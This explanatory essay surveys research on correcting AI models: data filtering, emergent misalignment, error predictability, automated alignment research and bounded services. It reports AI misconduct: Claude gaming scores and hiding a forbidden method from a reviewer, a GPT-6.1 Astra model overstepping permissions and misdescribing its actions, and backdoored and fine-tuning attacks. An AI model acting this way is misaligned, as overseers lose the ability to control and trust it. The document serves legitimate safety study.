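1. A program looked for documents with at least two terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
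2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge.

In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining set. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The result was hard to measure because a model can score 46% on the standard four-option test by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested whether a model assigned a high probability to the right answer without seeing the alternatives. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

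The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles broke one of those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts a model with such a safeguard to a harmless task could therefore remove the protection by accident.

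The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs less than $100 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could train longer, and suggest that the real obstacle is finding good training text. The public dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering also has a weakness that more training data would not fix. The filtered models answered dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search engine could look up what had been filtered out of its training data. An added safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

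Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and got models that were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is that a model needs to have read about a laboratory method to describe it, but needs no particular fact to be rude. Their models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, so nobody knows how well the method would work on frontier models.

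### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning is the usual way to correct a model and to turn a general model into a task-targeted one, but it can also change a model's behavior far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not disclose them. The examples did not mention ethics or people. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some claiming that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

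The same insecure code did not cause the change when the user in each example asked for it for a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned something closer to "act against the user" than "write flawed code". Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. That model misbehaved when the phrase was present but seemed normal in tests without it.

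Emergent misalignment also occurs in small models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using datasets such as bad medical advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which might help a developer choose what to test.

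The main danger for a company that builds a task-targeted system from a general model is that it tests only the task. An insurer might check 10,000 claims decisions but never ask the model for medical advice, although a customer could. Even a broad test can miss a rare fault. If the model misbehaves in 1% of unrelated conversations, a test of 100 such conversations has a 37% chance of finding nothing. The company would also have to repeat these tests after every update, so checking the model may take much longer than retraining it.

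Most companies do not fine-tune on deliberately harmful examples, and these experiments do not show that a few honest mistakes in the data have the same effect. But a company's records may contain a consistent pattern of bad conduct, such as years of unfairly rejected claims. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model can also pick up traits from a closely related teacher model through text that appears harmless. A purpose-built weather model avoids these problems because it has no broader behaviour to change.

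The damage seems easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's good behaviour.

### Whether larger models make more predictable mistakes

A predictable mistake is easier to correct, because users know what to check and developers know which examples to collect. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether scale makes mistakes more predictable. They compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganizing information.

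The newer models were right more often, but they still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty. When earlier models could not answer a question, they often refused or wrote something irrelevant. Newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, which people checking the answers often accepted.

Those models are now old, and later results suggest that the tendency to guess depends heavily on training. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The other, a version of GPT-5, answered almost as many correctly (22%) but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest.

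Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent mistakes from erratic ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, its error is all bias, but if its answers vary, part of the error is variance. They found that the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings the larger models were more erratic. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are therefore not reliably easier to anticipate.

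### Using capable models to correct others

Large models may still make correction easier by doing some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom have ties to Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct smaller models. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and tried to correct each in an open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

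Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeated the same steps:

1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results from the other copies.
2. Propose a training method and describe it in a short paper.
3. Submit the code to a second program, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate program for scoring.

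The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 34% but the geometric mean is 17%. They also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

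For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that Claude had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the corrections were far from complete, and in individual runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or improve it, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

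In another test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of 2,400 training examples that raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of test that produced the final score, so 65% may overstate the improvement.

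Claude sometimes cheated, and a monitoring program flagged 39 of its 1,601 attempts. In most of those, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of these became a reported result, but the monitor was also a copy of Claude, so the study cannot show how much cheating it missed.

The method works only on faults that someone has already identified and can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, concerns research where no such measure exists. It argues that even if AI systems doing this research do not sabotage it, they may produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer would then release a faulty model with more confidence than before.

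### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

About a month after Chen and colleagues published their study, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 launch of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a fault it considered serious. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the work it had permission to do and did not always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

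Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the problem behind the decision. The new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but it was also more likely to continue without asking and sometimes to use outside tools when this was unsafe. A user wants an agent to work around a missing file, for example, but not a locked account, and a model that learns to persist may not learn the difference. OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse while continuing to refine it.

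OpenAI has not published the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model overstepped. The case does show that one of the best-resourced companies in the field could not make this correction before its planned release date. It does not contradict the results from the automated researchers, which mostly corrected small models in 30-minute runs. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempted correction would take far longer to test.

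### The case for bounded services

GPT-6.1 Astra's problem arose because it had a broad choice of actions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that even very advanced AI does not need such a broad choice. He proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a text or designing a part. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones.

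Such a structure would give people several ways to find and correct faults:

- They can test a component separately, and reuse it once it has proved reliable.
- They can limit the information, memory and computing power each component receives.
- They can have one component criticize another's proposals, or compare answers from competing components.
- They can keep development separate from use, so that a product does not change itself while people rely on it.

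An insurer could use one service to read a claim, another to apply the policy and a third to look for mistakes. If the second wrongly approved a claim for flood damage, the insurer could correct that service without changing the other two.

A bounded service can still be large. Drexler notes that a translation system may need broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but its task still ends when it returns the text. His argument therefore supports limits on what a model does more than limits on its parameters or training compute.

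He does not claim that services would automatically be safe. He sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and accepts that people could use services to build such agents or to do harm directly.

### Whether agents will replace tools

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that limits of this kind will not last. A tool AI gives advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent AI acts itself. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools.

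Requiring a person to approve each step has an economic drawback, because that person soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If approval takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. Customers also want the result rather than advice on how to get it. People who stay in the process may come to rely on the AI and lose the skill to check it.

The other reason is that choosing actions can make a system more capable. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful.

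*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training models to be more effective on hard problems tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intend. It also says that companies want agents anyway because their customers do.

Later events have mostly supported Gwern's economic prediction, as the leading companies now sell agents that write software and operate computers. But many of Gwern's examples also fit Drexler's proposal, which includes agents with limited tasks. A self-driving taxi acts without approval at each turn, but its job still ends when the passenger gets out. Drexler claims that competition rewards good services and that buyers gain little from giving a system open-ended goals of its own.

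The disagreement is therefore about how much performance a developer gives up by setting limits. An invoice-sorter would probably lose none. For an agent that runs a research project for a week, a strict list of permitted actions could prevent much of the useful work. GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably learned when to stop, which also weakens the argument that an agent can simply choose not to act. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and OpenAI's decision is an example of this.

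### Faults between components

Dividing a system into services creates another problem, because components that pass their own tests can fail together. Suppose one component is designed to write dates with the day first and the next is designed to read them with the month first. An insurance claim dated 3 April is then read as 4 March, before the policy began, and the insurer rejects it.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Five components form 10 pairs and 20 form 190, not counting interactions among three or more. Drexler expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, and thought researchers would learn to handle them through experience.

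Checks between components are also weaker if the components tend to make the same mistakes. If one model gets 5% of claims wrong and a second misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of claims remain wrong. If the two learned from similar data and the second misses 60% of the errors, 3% remain wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on a public leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

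The main reply is that people can see what passes between components, which they cannot easily do inside a single large model. The insurer can record each message, require a fixed date format and trace a wrong decision to the step where it began. Drexler's proposal also includes tests of the whole system, which matter most after a correction because other components may have adapted to the old fault. If the policy component learned to ignore dates because they were often wrong, fixing the date format will not make it start using them.
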